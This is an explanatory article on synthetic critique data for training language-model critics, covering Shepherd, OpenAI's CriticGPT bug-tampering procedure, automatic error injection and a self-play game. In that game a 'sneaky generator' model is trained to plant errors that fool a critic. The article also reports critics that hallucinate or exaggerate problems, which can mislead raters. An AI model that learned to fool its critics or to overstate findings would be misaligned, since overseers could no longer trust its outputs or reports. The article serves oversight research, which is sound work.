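# Synthetic critique data and critique fine-tuning of language models

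## What a critique is and why training text contains few of them

A critique is a text that judges a given answer and names its errors, with reasons. Developers want models that write good critiques because people need help checking what models produce, and because practice at finding errors may make a model better at avoiding them. But critiques are rare in the text that models learn from, so developers create synthetic critique data. They plant errors in good answers, have strong models write critiques, and discard the critiques that fail a check. Critique fine-tuning trains a question-answering model on this data instead of on worked answers.

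### Training terms

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the model assigns a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Most of the model's abilities come from this stage.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on a much smaller set of texts, typically questions followed by the kind of answer developers want. Developers can change all the parameters, or they can freeze them and train a small number of added ones, a method called LoRA that uses fewer computing resources.

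In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own outputs rather than from target texts. Each output receives a reward, and training raises the probability of outputs with high rewards. The reward can come from a mechanical check, such as comparing the final number with a known answer. Where no such check exists, developers often use a reward model, a second model trained on people's preferences to predict how good an output is.

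### The triple of question, answer and critique

Critique data comes in triples: a question x, an answer y and a critique c. Suppose x is "Seven boxes hold 12 pens each, but 5 pens are missing. How many pens are there?" and y is "Seven times 12 is 74. 74 minus 5 is 69. The answer is 69." A good c would be "The error is in the first step. Seven times 12 is 84, not 74. The multiplication dropped the carried 1. The subtraction is sound but starts from the wrong number, and the answer should be 79. Verdict: incorrect." This critique locates the error, explains it and ends with a verdict on whether the answer is correct. Neither "incorrect" nor "79" alone would identify the mistake.

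A critic is a model that writes the critique c, and a solver is a model that writes the answer y. In supervised fine-tuning, a solver is trained to maximize log p(y | x), the log probability of the answer given the question. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) gives the critic's objective as log p(c | x, y), where y is part of the input and may be wrong.

Developers use critiques in three ways. One is to help people judge answers. Someone who would have overlooked the dropped 1 can confirm the error in seconds once a critique points it out. OpenAI's CriticGPT does this for computer code.

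Critiques can also guide a model's revisions. Without changing GPT-3, then a leading model, Akyürek and colleagues trained a critic less than 1/200 its size to comment on its drafts. They first trained the critic on existing critiques with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on the quality of GPT-3's revised answer. On summarizing, planning everyday actions and sorting words, text-similarity scores were up to 10% higher, in relative terms, than with other ways of producing critiques.

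The remaining use of critiques is to make a model better at solving problems. In critique fine-tuning, the model is trained to reproduce critiques and then used only to answer questions.

### Why such text is scarce

People publish finished work. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that writers who notice a mistake in an article delete it rather than leave it in and add a correction. Published proofs and textbook solutions also show only the final version, so the web text a model learns from contains many finished answers but few that come with a judgment.

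Two studies support this. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used a language model to classify 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web text. Passages that check a result or abandon a failing approach were infrequent even there. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "However" in datasets for supervised fine-tuning. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained none of them. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians were 30 and 170. The count is crude, since "However" has many uses besides self-correction, but the gap is large. Self-correcting text is therefore no longer scarce for developers willing to train on other models' output.

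Text that marks errors in someone else's answer was even scarcer. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) identified only one public dataset that marked mistakes in language model outputs: PRM800K, which covers solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems.

Some naturally occurring text does contain criticism. Programmers review one another's code before accepting a change, and they attach their comments to particular lines, which shows where each problem is. But the comments often depend on code that the reader cannot see, and many concern style. Peer reviews of scientific papers give reasons at length, but the "answer" they critique is a whole paper, much of the complaint may be about novelty or presentation, and there is no answer key for checking whether the referee was right. Wikipedia's edit histories record what an editor changed, but often not why. Forum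 replies are the most plentiful source and the closest in form to a triple, since someone asks a question, someone answers and someone else objects. But they also contain many jokes, side questions and mistaken objections.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) list earlier datasets of peer reviews, story critiques, and disagreements from Twitter and Reddit, but they paid for new critiques instead.

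### Two early collections

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI hired hourly contractors, called labelers. The main task was to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. The labelers first wrote their own topics and over 6,000 summaries, covering more than 2,000 passages. A model trained on these produced new summaries, and the labelers wrote critiques of them, each describing one issue and rating its severity from minor to critical. The training set contained 15,277 critiques of topic summaries and 19,194 from other summarizing and question-answering tasks. In a further round, the labelers judged whether model-written critiques were valid and helpful, adding 41,724 training examples.

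To test the critic, the team gave labelers a summary and asked them to list every flaw. Half of the labelers also saw eight critiques from the model, and they found about 50% more flaws than the others. Labelers found something to criticize in 54% of model-written summaries without help and in 78% with it.

A labeler who reads eight plausible critiques may accept false ones, so an increase in reported flaws doesn't prove that labelers found more real ones. The team had therefore also paid labelers to write misleading summaries, each with a severe but well-hidden flaw, and to record what the flaw was. Other labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without. The labelers who wrote the misleading summaries accepted 71% of the assisted critiques as valid and 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. This early use of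 planted errors was valuable because the writer of each summary knew for certain what was wrong with it.

Human critiques were still substantially more helpful than the model's. The model could also answer yes or no to whether a summary had flaws, and these answers picked out good summaries better than its written critiques did. That gap did not shrink as models grew. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that models detect problems they do not put into words.

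A year later Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Shepherd*, tried the free source. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and from 16 question-oriented sections of Reddit. The post served as the question, a direct comment as the answer and a reply to that comment as the critique. Good questions and answers were easy to find. Much of the data, though, contained no usable critique, and the team at Meta needed several filters to find the part that did:

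- Keywords such as "wrong", "incorrect" or "beg to differ" had to appear in the reply, or else the answerer had to have edited the answer after the reply came in.
- A reply that declared an answer wrong needed more than two net votes, and more votes than the answer itself.
- Each post could contribute only one critique, and the team dropped texts with links, images or offensive language.

Votes measure popularity, which depends on a reply's tone as well as its point. One Stack Overflow reply that ended up in the training data tells the answerer "You are obviously wrong", gives a correct-sounding reason about Internet Explorer 9, and then asks for somebody to kill the browser.

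The team added critiques from expert annotators at a quoted price of $8 each. After cleaning, 1,317 remained, which puts their cost above $10,000. The team then trained Shepherd, a critic with 7 billion parameters, on a total of about 8,000 examples. Human raters preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's in 49.6% of comparisons, in effect a tie, while GPT-4 preferred them in 56% when used as the rater. The critic scored better when the training set contained more expert annotations.

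The raters also found that Shepherd made helpful suggestions more often than ChatGPT but got the verdict wrong more often. Even a correct verdict could come with false reasoning. For example, Shepherd objected to the answer that some frogs eat fruit and vegetables. This agreed with the reference answer, that frogs eat insects, but Shepherd then falsely claimed that other frog species are herbivores that live mainly on plants.

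### Whether the missing text matters

All this effort rests on the assumption that a model performs worse if it has not seen errors and their corrections. Two studies of pretraining test that assumption in opposite ways.

Ye and colleagues generated all their training text with a program. It wrote school-style math problems in which some quantities depend on others, with solutions that compute one quantity per step. The program inserted a false start before a correct step with a set probability. Each false start named a quantity that could not yet be computed, followed by a marker retracting it. They trained one small GPT-2-style model on these solutions and another on the same number of tokens of error-free solutions. Because the error-free solutions were shorter, the second model's training text covered more problems.

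The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On test problems needing 23, the model trained on error-free text got 78% right, while the model whose training text contained a false start at roughly half the steps got 94%. Models trained on text with false starts still wrote mostly correct steps. Those trained with a false-start rate of 20% retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average.

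Crude errors also helped, but too many of them lowered accuracy. The researchers took a step from later in the same solution and inserted it early as a fake mistake. At a rate of 10%, this raised average accuracy over all tests from 91.8% to 95.5%. At 50%, the average fell to 74.6%.

Adding the same material later was much less effective. LoRA fine-tuning on false starts and retractions did not significantly improve a model that had learned only from error-free solutions. Full fine-tuning helped, but only with about as much data as pretraining. Ye and colleagues conclude from this that developers should include errors and corrections in the pretraining text. The evidence is clean but narrow, since it covers one kind of mistake in one artificial kind of problem. The retractions also give no reasons, so they are corrections rather than critiques.

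*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested whether ordinary language models could reach the right answer after being given faulty reasoning. It used 40 snapshots of OLMo-2, an openly documented family of models, saved at different points of pretraining. The snapshots answered six sets of questions on mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. Each question came with reasoning that led to a wrong answer, usually because a stronger model had inserted a small error, followed by the word "Wait,".

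Model snapshots pointed out an error in the doctored reasoning at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of snapshot and question set. When the faulty reasoning came from the snapshot's own earlier failure, they did so in 154 of 240. Accuracy on the doctored reasoning rose with the logarithm of pretraining computation, with an average correlation of 0.76. An OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters was already writing things like "Wait, we forgot the cow!" after 198 billion tokens, early in its training. The researchers were surprised to see this in models that had learned from ordinary web text.

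One success per question set is an easy standard to meet. The researchers also counted every correct answer as a sign of reflection, although a model that ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem from scratch would get the same score. They separately counted outputs that explicitly acknowledge a mistake, which is stronger evidence, and that count also rose with pretraining.

In both studies, models noticed errors more easily than they fixed them. Ye and colleagues could predict with 99% accuracy, from the internal state of a model trained on error-free text, whether a given quantity was ready to compute. On steps where the model had made an error, the prediction was right about 60% of the time. Yet letting the model retry whenever this method detected an error raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. In the OLMo-2 snapshots, the model explicitly acknowledged its own errors more often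 as pretraining progressed, on every question set, but its success at correcting them improved much less consistently.

They part ways over whether correction needs special data. The likeliest reason is the difference in starting text. The program-made solutions contained no errors at all, whereas web text contains a few corrections, and a large model may need only a few. An experiment by Tsui fits this reading. Tsui put the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own reply, and measured how much less often the model recovered in the second case:

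blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special reasoning training. In one example, a model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 in the user's message but not in its own reply. LoRA fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of errors and corrections cut the blind spot by 76%, and appending "Wait" cut it by 89.3% with no training. So for models trained on web text, a good part of the problem is that they don't use an ability they already have.

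Training on more text that shows checking and backtracking still helps. Gandhi and colleagues trained two small models on a number puzzle with the same reinforcement learning. Qwen-2.5-3B, which already tended to check its work and backtrack, reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B, which did not, reached about 30%. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already sometimes does. After further pretraining on web mathematics filtered for these behaviors, Llama matched Qwen's progress. Brief training on example solutions that showed checking and backtracking had a similar effect, even when all the solutions were wrong. *First Try Matters* (2025) likewise reports higher accuracy after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning with more rounds of reflection, with the number of training tokens held equal.

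These results concern models that check their own reasoning as they go, which is related to critiquing a finished answer but is a different task. They also rely heavily on inserted errors. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made unprompted and showed them to the same models as a user's work, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. For the mistakes they missed, the test cannot show whether a model lacked the knowledge to see the error or had it and failed to apply it.

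## Paying people to plant errors: the CriticGPT procedure

Saunders and colleagues used planted flaws to test a critic. Two years later, another team at OpenAI paid people to plant bugs in computer programs and used the results to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

OpenAI built CriticGPT for the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. The company trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters' comparisons of answers are used to train a reward model. If the raters overlooked a bug, the reward model learned to favor buggy code. OpenAI explained in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that ChatGPT's mistakes became subtler and harder to spot as the model improved.

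Planting known errors is a much older practice than language modeling. In the 1970s, software engineers hid errors in a program, kept a record of them, and asked testers to find them. The engineers used the share of planted errors that testers missed to estimate how many real errors remained. The CriticGPT team instead used its records to tell the people ranking critiques what a good critique had to mention.

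### From a working program to ranked critiques

Each task began with a question from ChatGPT's training data and ChatGPT's answer to it. The team chose answers in which at least half of the lines were Python code and kept only the largest block of code. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

A contractor first edited the program to introduce a subtle bug, a step the team called tampering. In the paper's example, a user had asked for a function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's correct answer used this expression:

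`[ [] for _ in range(n) ]`

Python evaluates the inner `[]` n times and creates n separate empty lists. The contractor replaced the expression with a shorter one:

`[ [] ] * n`

This creates a single empty list and fills the outer list with n references to it. For n = 3, both versions print as `[ [], [], [] ]`, so a user who glances at the output sees nothing wrong. But when the user adds "a" to the first list, the original program gives `[ ["a"], [], [] ]`, while the altered one gives `[ ["a"], ["a"], ["a"] ]`. Python's official documentation warns that this behavior "often haunts new Python programmers".

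The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. In this example, they explained that the expression creates several references to the same list, so editing one list changes them all.

To check that the bug was hard enough to find, the contractor had an existing critic write three critiques of the altered program. If all three caught the bug, the contractor tried a trickier bug. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but found that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both researchers and critics to find. Over several months of collection, the team twice gave the contractors a newer critic. As a result, ChatGPT sometimes missed many of the bugs, and an early CriticGPT sometimes missed many others.

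One miss in three is a lenient standard. A bug that the critic catches 80% of the time still has about an even chance of passing, since the chance of catching it three times in a row is 0.8³, or 51%. The lenient standard helps with the next step, which works best when some critiques mention the bug and others do not.

Finally, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered program: three written by models and the contractor's own description. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it included the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall compared with the other three. In the example, one critique explained the shared references. Another made the nitpick that the function name `n_lists` was not very descriptive.

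Contractors tended to score their own descriptions higher than independent raters did, but they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful than their own.

McAleese and colleagues describe the tampered programs as the large majority of the training data. Dividing their token totals by the average lengths implies a smaller majority, about 7,300 tampered programs to 5,700 untouched ones.

### Why the team did not just use ChatGPT's own mistakes

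McAleese and colleagues had four objections to the simpler procedure of sampling several critiques of each unmodified ChatGPT answer and asking people which critique is best. Style affects people's preferences, so a well-written critique can win without finding anything important. Some critiques make obscure claims that raters struggle to check. If every critique misses a serious bug, raters may miss it too and so not penalize the omission. And many answers contain no severe bug, so ranking critiques of them teaches a critic little about finding one.

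With a planted bug, the rater already knows one thing a good critique must contain. When judging critiques of `[ [] ] * n`, for example, the rater can mark down any that don't mention shared references. This takes far less skill than finding the bug, and two raters are likely to agree.

When two raters compared the same pair of critiques of ordinary, low-rated ChatGPT code, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed much more often when the code contained a planted bug and they could read its description. On the separate questions, raters agreed most about whether a critique had caught the known bug, and less about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. The reward model is trained on these rankings, so disagreement between raters gives it contradictory training data.

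The team trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code to see how much the planted bugs contributed. These critics did far worse on both natural and planted bugs. The result on natural bugs is more informative, since practice on planted bugs should help critics find more of them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that low agreement between raters led to a worse reward model.

However, this evidence is weaker than the rest of the paper's because GPT-4 stood in for the human raters. Leaving out the tampered programs also removes more than half of the examples, and the team did not report a version with the same number of untouched programs, so some of the loss may come from having less data.

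Planting a bug might leave other traces in the code, such as a change of style, and a critic could learn to detect those instead of the bug. To check for this, the team trained classifiers to tell tampered programs from sound ones. Small classifiers did poorly and accuracy rose smoothly with model size, so the edits left no obvious traces.

Saunders and colleagues had found that a model's yes-or-no answers were better than its written critiques at picking out good summaries. McAleese and colleagues, however, found that critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where their largest classifier was most confidently wrong. They tentatively concluded that training a classifier does not bring out all the information a model has about a program's faults.

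### The reward model and the reinforcement learning step

The team trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings. Its training data included all the critique comparisons and as much of ChatGPT's ordinary preference data as the computing budget allowed. The team then trained the critic on the reward model's scores using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Both models started from the same checkpoints as their ChatGPT counterparts, which made it easier to see what the critique data had added.

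The contractors' bug descriptions influenced the critic only through the rankings. The critic was not trained to reproduce the descriptions, so the procedure differs from the supervised fine-tuning that produced Shepherd.

Reinforcement learning made the critic cautious. A larger share of the problems it reported were real (higher precision), but it reported a smaller share of the real problems (lower recall). On natural bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than those of the standard ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attributed this partly to the caution and partly to having used less computing to train CriticGPT.

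### Searching for a longer critique

To recover some of the lost coverage, the team added a search that runs each time the critic reviews a program. A CriticGPT critique consists of passages quoted from the program, called highlights, each followed by a comment. The search, named Force Sampling Beam Search, makes the critic keep adding highlights:

1. The search inserts the marker that opens a quotation, so the critic has to pick a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
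2. The reward model scores the versions, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search inserts another opening marker after each of those two, and the critic writes four continuations of each, which makes eight new critiques.
4. The scoring and continuing repeat until there have been four rounds.

The rounds produce 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. From all 28, the search picks the one with the highest total:

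total = reward model score + λ × number of highlights

Each highlight in a critique adds λ, the length modifier, to the critique's reward score. Suppose a critique with two highlights has a reward score of 1.0 and one with four highlights has a score of 0.7. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the shorter critique ranks higher. If λ is 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.5, so the longer one does. The team tried four settings, which produced an average of two, three, four and five highlights, and used the one that averaged four for most of its results.

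A longer critique is more likely to mention any particular bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or hallucinate a bug that isn't in the program. The team also found that models that hallucinated more bugs caught more real ones. Changing λ adjusts this trade-off without retraining the critic.

One of the paper's samples shows CriticGPT finding a real bug and exaggerating other problems. The task was to write a function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's full path started with those characters, so files in a directory with a similar name, such as `/safedir-old`, would also pass. CriticGPT correctly identified this flaw. It then complained that opening the file in read-only mode ignored other possible uses and might create vulnerabilities, although the user had asked for no other mode. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge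 that CriticGPT overstated the severity of every problem except the first.

The search accounted for only part of the improvement. When the team applied the same search and reward model to ChatGPT, its critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. Nobody knew which setting of λ was best for training a solver. Finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and RLHF for each setting, which the team considered too expensive.

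### How CriticGPT compared with people and with ChatGPT

The team used two sets of test programs. One contained planted bugs held back from training. The other contained natural bugs, which were real model mistakes from programming tasks where a person rating ChatGPT's answers had given a low score and pointed out a clear problem. This selection excluded natural bugs that everyone had missed, which are the ones a critic would be most useful for.

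On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%, counting each tie as half a win. (The 63% in the paper's summary is for the comparison with human critiques, while the 63% in OpenAI's announcement is for the comparison with ChatGPT's.) On planted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

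The humans were contractors from the same pool, who could run the code and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. ChatGPT, without any critique training, still caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to how short the human reviews were, then to the contractors' limited knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They accept that better reviewers surely exist.

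Preferences between critiques also reflect format. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024), who had managed the OpenAI team, called the comparison with ChatGPT "somewhat unfair", noting that the contractors had instructions about what a critique should look like and ChatGPT did not follow them exactly.

### The thirtyfold figure

To compare critique training with making the model bigger, the team trained versions of CriticGPT and ChatGPT at many sizes, some with as little as one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs, but CriticGPT missed fewer than ChatGPT at every size, even without the search. Extending the ChatGPT trend suggested that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more pretraining compute to match CriticGPT.

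McAleese and colleagues call the thirtyfold figure a naive extrapolation. Leike added a more serious qualification: the test bugs came from the same process as the training bugs, so CriticGPT was bound to do well on them. The figure is therefore an estimate of how much training on this kind of planted bug helps in finding more of the same kind.

The best evidence on natural bugs is a smaller comparison with a version of ChatGPT that the team trained with about the same effort as CriticGPT, but on ordinary ChatGPT data. CriticGPT without the search had higher precision and higher recall than this version, so the critique data did teach something that carried over to natural bugs.

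What CriticGPT learned from planted bugs carried over only partly to natural ones. Without the search, it performed better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) had found a similar problem in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write questions either to fool a model or in the standard way. Models trained on the questions meant to fool usually did better on other adversarial datasets, but worse on a varied collection of tests from elsewhere.

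### Errors in answers rated "flawless"

The team also tried CriticGPT outside programming, having it write one critique of each answer in a large set of ChatGPT training answers. First raters had called all of these answers "flawless", and most did not involve code. When a critique raised a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate exercise without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

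The 24% and 6% figures have different bases, so they do not show a fourfold increase in detected errors. The 24% covers only the answers in which CriticGPT raised a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. McAleese and colleagues do not report what share of answers the critic flagged. If it flagged 300 answers out of 1,000, 24% would be 72 answers, or 7.2% of the total, only slightly more than the second raters found unaided. If it flagged 800, the share would be 19.2%.

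The contractors in the first group had also just read an argument that the answer was faulty, and some may have been persuaded by a false argument. Still, the critic found hundreds of errors that a first rater had missed, in kinds of answers it had not been trained to critique.

### People working with the critic

In another experiment, contractors wrote critiques starting from a draft by CriticGPT. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added new ones.

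The resulting critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and on natural bugs, other raters preferred them in 60.4% of comparisons. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own critiques but contained fewer hallucinated problems and nitpicks, though contractors working alone produced the fewest. The teams achieved a better combination of coverage and accuracy than the critic alone could at any search setting. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, so they seem to have contributed mainly by removing false or trivial complaints.

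Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind later noted in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT outperformed individual people but did not help human-machine teams exceed the critic's own performance. That is right about coverage, but it leaves out that the teams made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone.

Their own experiments on fact-checking model-written sentences suggest one reason such teams may fall short. Raters relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, but were better at judging when to trust it if they saw only search results and quoted evidence. A critique resembles the assistant's explanation and verdict because it gives the rater a finished argument.

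### A test of whether people judged better

All these experiments measured the quality of critiques. Another tested whether critiques served their purpose of helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. It used difficult programming-competition problems with tests that could establish whether a program worked. Contractors saw one program that passed and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running any code. Some of them also saw a critique of each program.

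Contractors who had the critiques did slightly better on average, but the difference was small enough to be noise. McAleese and colleagues describe the results as broadly negative, while Leike, who called this "the real test", considered them inconclusive.

The conditions were hard for the critic because the team had to sample ChatGPT many times to find working solutions to such difficult problems, while an early version of the critic had one attempt at each program and no search. The failure may therefore be weak evidence about the finished CriticGPT. But the project still lacks direct evidence that critiques made people's verdicts more accurate on problems where they needed the help.

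### What the team left unsolved

The tampered programs were short, averaging about 400 tokens, and none involved several files. The team did not study bugs spread over many parts of a program, which are harder to describe in a comment on one passage. CriticGPT still often hallucinated problems, though less often than ChatGPT, and OpenAI reported that raters sometimes made mistakes after reading its false claims.

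McAleese and colleagues also stated that the planted bugs were quite different from natural ones, being more severe on average and harder for people to find. They suggested training models to plant errors that look more like a model's usual mistakes. Later studies confirmed that realism matters. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) found that bugs a model planted on request clustered in a few types, one of which includes the shared-list error above. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found that AI reviewers of chip designs missed real bugs more often than artificial ones.

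OpenAI wanted better critiques so that raters would produce better data and ChatGPT would write better code. The largest gap in the project is that the team never compared a solver trained on ratings made with CriticGPT's help to one trained on ordinary ratings. The experiment would have cost too much, and the team instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. McAleese and colleagues named one way this assumption could fail. A critic may have consistent biases, and if raters absorb them, the errors in the ratings will all point in the same direction.

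When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was beginning to bring similar models into its rating process. By December 2025 the company had a different code reviewer, which could search a whole codebase and run programs. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) credited CriticGPT with shaping their methods, but wrote that it had been designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

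## Planting errors automatically, and whether they resemble real ones

For CriticGPT's training data, contractors edited each program by hand. Many later projects get flawed answers more cheaply. They collect a model's own failures, tell a model to add errors to a correct answer, alter correct answers by rule, or train a model to write errors that a critic misses. The method determines how much the developer knows about each error, and therefore how much help the critique writer gets. It is less clear whether critics trained this way can find natural errors, and two recent studies offer conflicting evidence.

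### Wrong solutions to math problems

*Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoMathCritique, a pipeline that produced 76,321 solutions with step-by-step critiques. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama3-8B, a small open model, wrote most of the solutions.

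The simplest way to get wrong solutions is to sample many and keep those whose final answer is wrong. These errors are natural, but the developer doesn't know which step went wrong or how. This method also takes more samples as the model improves. A model that solves a question 95% of the time fails only about once in 20 attempts. Comparing final answers also misses solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Critique to Verify* (2025) limits the extra sampling by saving the attempts that a solver makes anyway during reinforcement learning.

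Xi and colleagues start from a correct solution, keep its first few steps, and have the model rewrite the rest at a higher temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random. If the new answer is wrong, the error almost certainly comes after the steps they kept. If it is still right, they restart from another step and add more randomness. This method gives the rough location of the error but not its kind, and the extra randomness may cause slips that the model would not normally make.

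The pipeline can also prompt the model to insert a mistake. The prompt lists common reasoning errors and gives examples of correct solutions alongside versions with errors added. After writing the false step, the model continues from it to a final answer, with up to 16 attempts to get a wrong one. The developer then knows where the error is and what kind it is, as with CriticGPT's planted bugs, but knows nothing about its severity except that it changed the final answer.

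The weakness of this method is that the errors can be unrealistic. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* and found that the models often announced that they were making a mistake, or made one that looked unnatural.

AutoMathCritique uses GPT-4o to write the critiques. For every wrong solution, the prompt includes a correct one. It also includes the likely starting point of the error if the error came from added randomness, or its exact location and nature if it was inserted.

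One of the paper's examples asks how many positive integers x make x² + 4x + 4 less than 20. The solution rewrites the condition as (x + 2)² < 16 and answers 5. The critique correctly states that the right-hand side should still be 20, which gives a count of 2. But only x = 1 satisfies the incorrect inequality, so the answer of 5 must come from another mistake. The critique targets the first error and doesn't explain the later one.

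Xi and colleagues trained critics on this data and tested them on mistakes a solver made without being prompted to. The solver, based on Llama3-8B, answered 17.2% of MATH questions correctly on its own. Its accuracy rose to 24.3% when it revised its solutions using critiques from a critic of the same size, to 33.9% with a 70-billion-parameter critic, and to 40.0% with GPT-4o as the critic. So the data helped with natural errors, but the trained critics learned from natural and planted errors together, and we can't tell from these scores how much each contributed.

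### Altering correct answers by rule

A rule gives the developer the place of the error, its kind and the correct version, at almost no cost. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, used rules to train critics for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The critic sees the task, the earlier actions, a screenshot and the next proposed action, and judges whether that action helps. Recordings of completed tasks contain almost nothing but correct actions, so the team's rules turn these into four kinds of error:

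- The agent misreads the state of the screen. For example, it types into a field before clicking on it, or keeps scrolling at the end of a page.
- The agent fails to recover from a wrong turn. The rule inserts a screen from another, similar-looking task and treats every action except "back" as wrong.
- The agent stops before finishing the task, or carries on after finishing it.
- The agent clicks on the wrong button or link.

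A rule can label a valid action as an error, such as closing a window on an unexpected screen when that might work as well as going back. Rules also produce some types of error far more readily than others. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses templates to corrupt steps in symbolic logic, and these produced many confusions of "and" with "or" but far fewer circular arguments. The researchers had to rebalance their 20,000 training examples to keep the common types from dominating.

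### Training a model to fool the critic

Fixed rules keep producing the same errors even after the critic has learned to catch them. In *SPC* (Self-Play Critic), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead trained an opponent that improves along with the critic. Their approach builds on prover-verifier games, in which a strong model writes whole solutions for a weaker one to score. These games aim to make the solutions easier to follow.

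Both players in SPC began as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One, the "sneaky generator", learned to turn correct steps into incorrect ones using pairs from PRM800K, the human-labeled collection of model solutions. The other learned to critique steps from the same collection. They then played rounds of the following game:

1. A solver writes a correct solution, and the generator rewrites one of its steps.
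2. The solver finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. The rewritten step counts as an error only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original succeed and all the attempts from the rewritten step fail.
3. The critic judges the rewritten step. If it detects the error, it earns a reward of +1 and the generator gets −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.
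4. Reinforcement learning updates both models. The generator also gets −1 for a step that fails the test for being an error.

The second step of the game measures how severe an error is, which methods that use less compute leave almost unknown. This step takes a lot of compute because each candidate needs many completions and most candidates fail the test. Even after two rounds of training, only 33.6% of the generator's changes made the solver fail. The test also discards milder errors, such as a false step from which the solver recovers one time in ten.

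Chen and colleagues tested the critic on ProcessBench, a collection of model solutions in which people have marked the errors. On an equal mix of correct and incorrect steps, its accuracy rose from 70.8% before the game to 77.7% after two rounds. The critic had already learned from natural errors in PRM800K, so the game with planted errors improved it beyond that earlier training.

The results on DeltaBench, which contains longer reasoning, are less encouraging. The critic's average score rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but the share of errors it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. The average improved only because the critic accepted many more of the correct steps.

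The game also needs a generator and critic of similar strength. After one round, the generator fooled the updated critic only 13.2% of the time, and adding training data from that matchup lowered the critic's ProcessBench accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. The best result came from pairing the generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) handles the same problem through the reward. Its bug-planting agent loses points for bugs that the solver nearly always or almost never fixes. The system also turns the solver's failed repairs into new bugs, which adds natural errors to the planted ones.

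### Deliberate and accidental bugs

Another way to get realistic errors is to give a model ordinary work and collect the mistakes it makes. In BugPilot, Sonwane and colleagues had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 add new features to existing software. Whenever a feature broke one of the software's tests, they kept the broken version. For comparison, they told the same agent to plant bugs.

The accidental bugs had a more natural mix of types than the deliberate ones. But the prompt for the deliberate bugs had suggested the types that were most common among them, hidden shared state and shared references, so their narrow range may be due as much to the prompt as to planting bugs deliberately.

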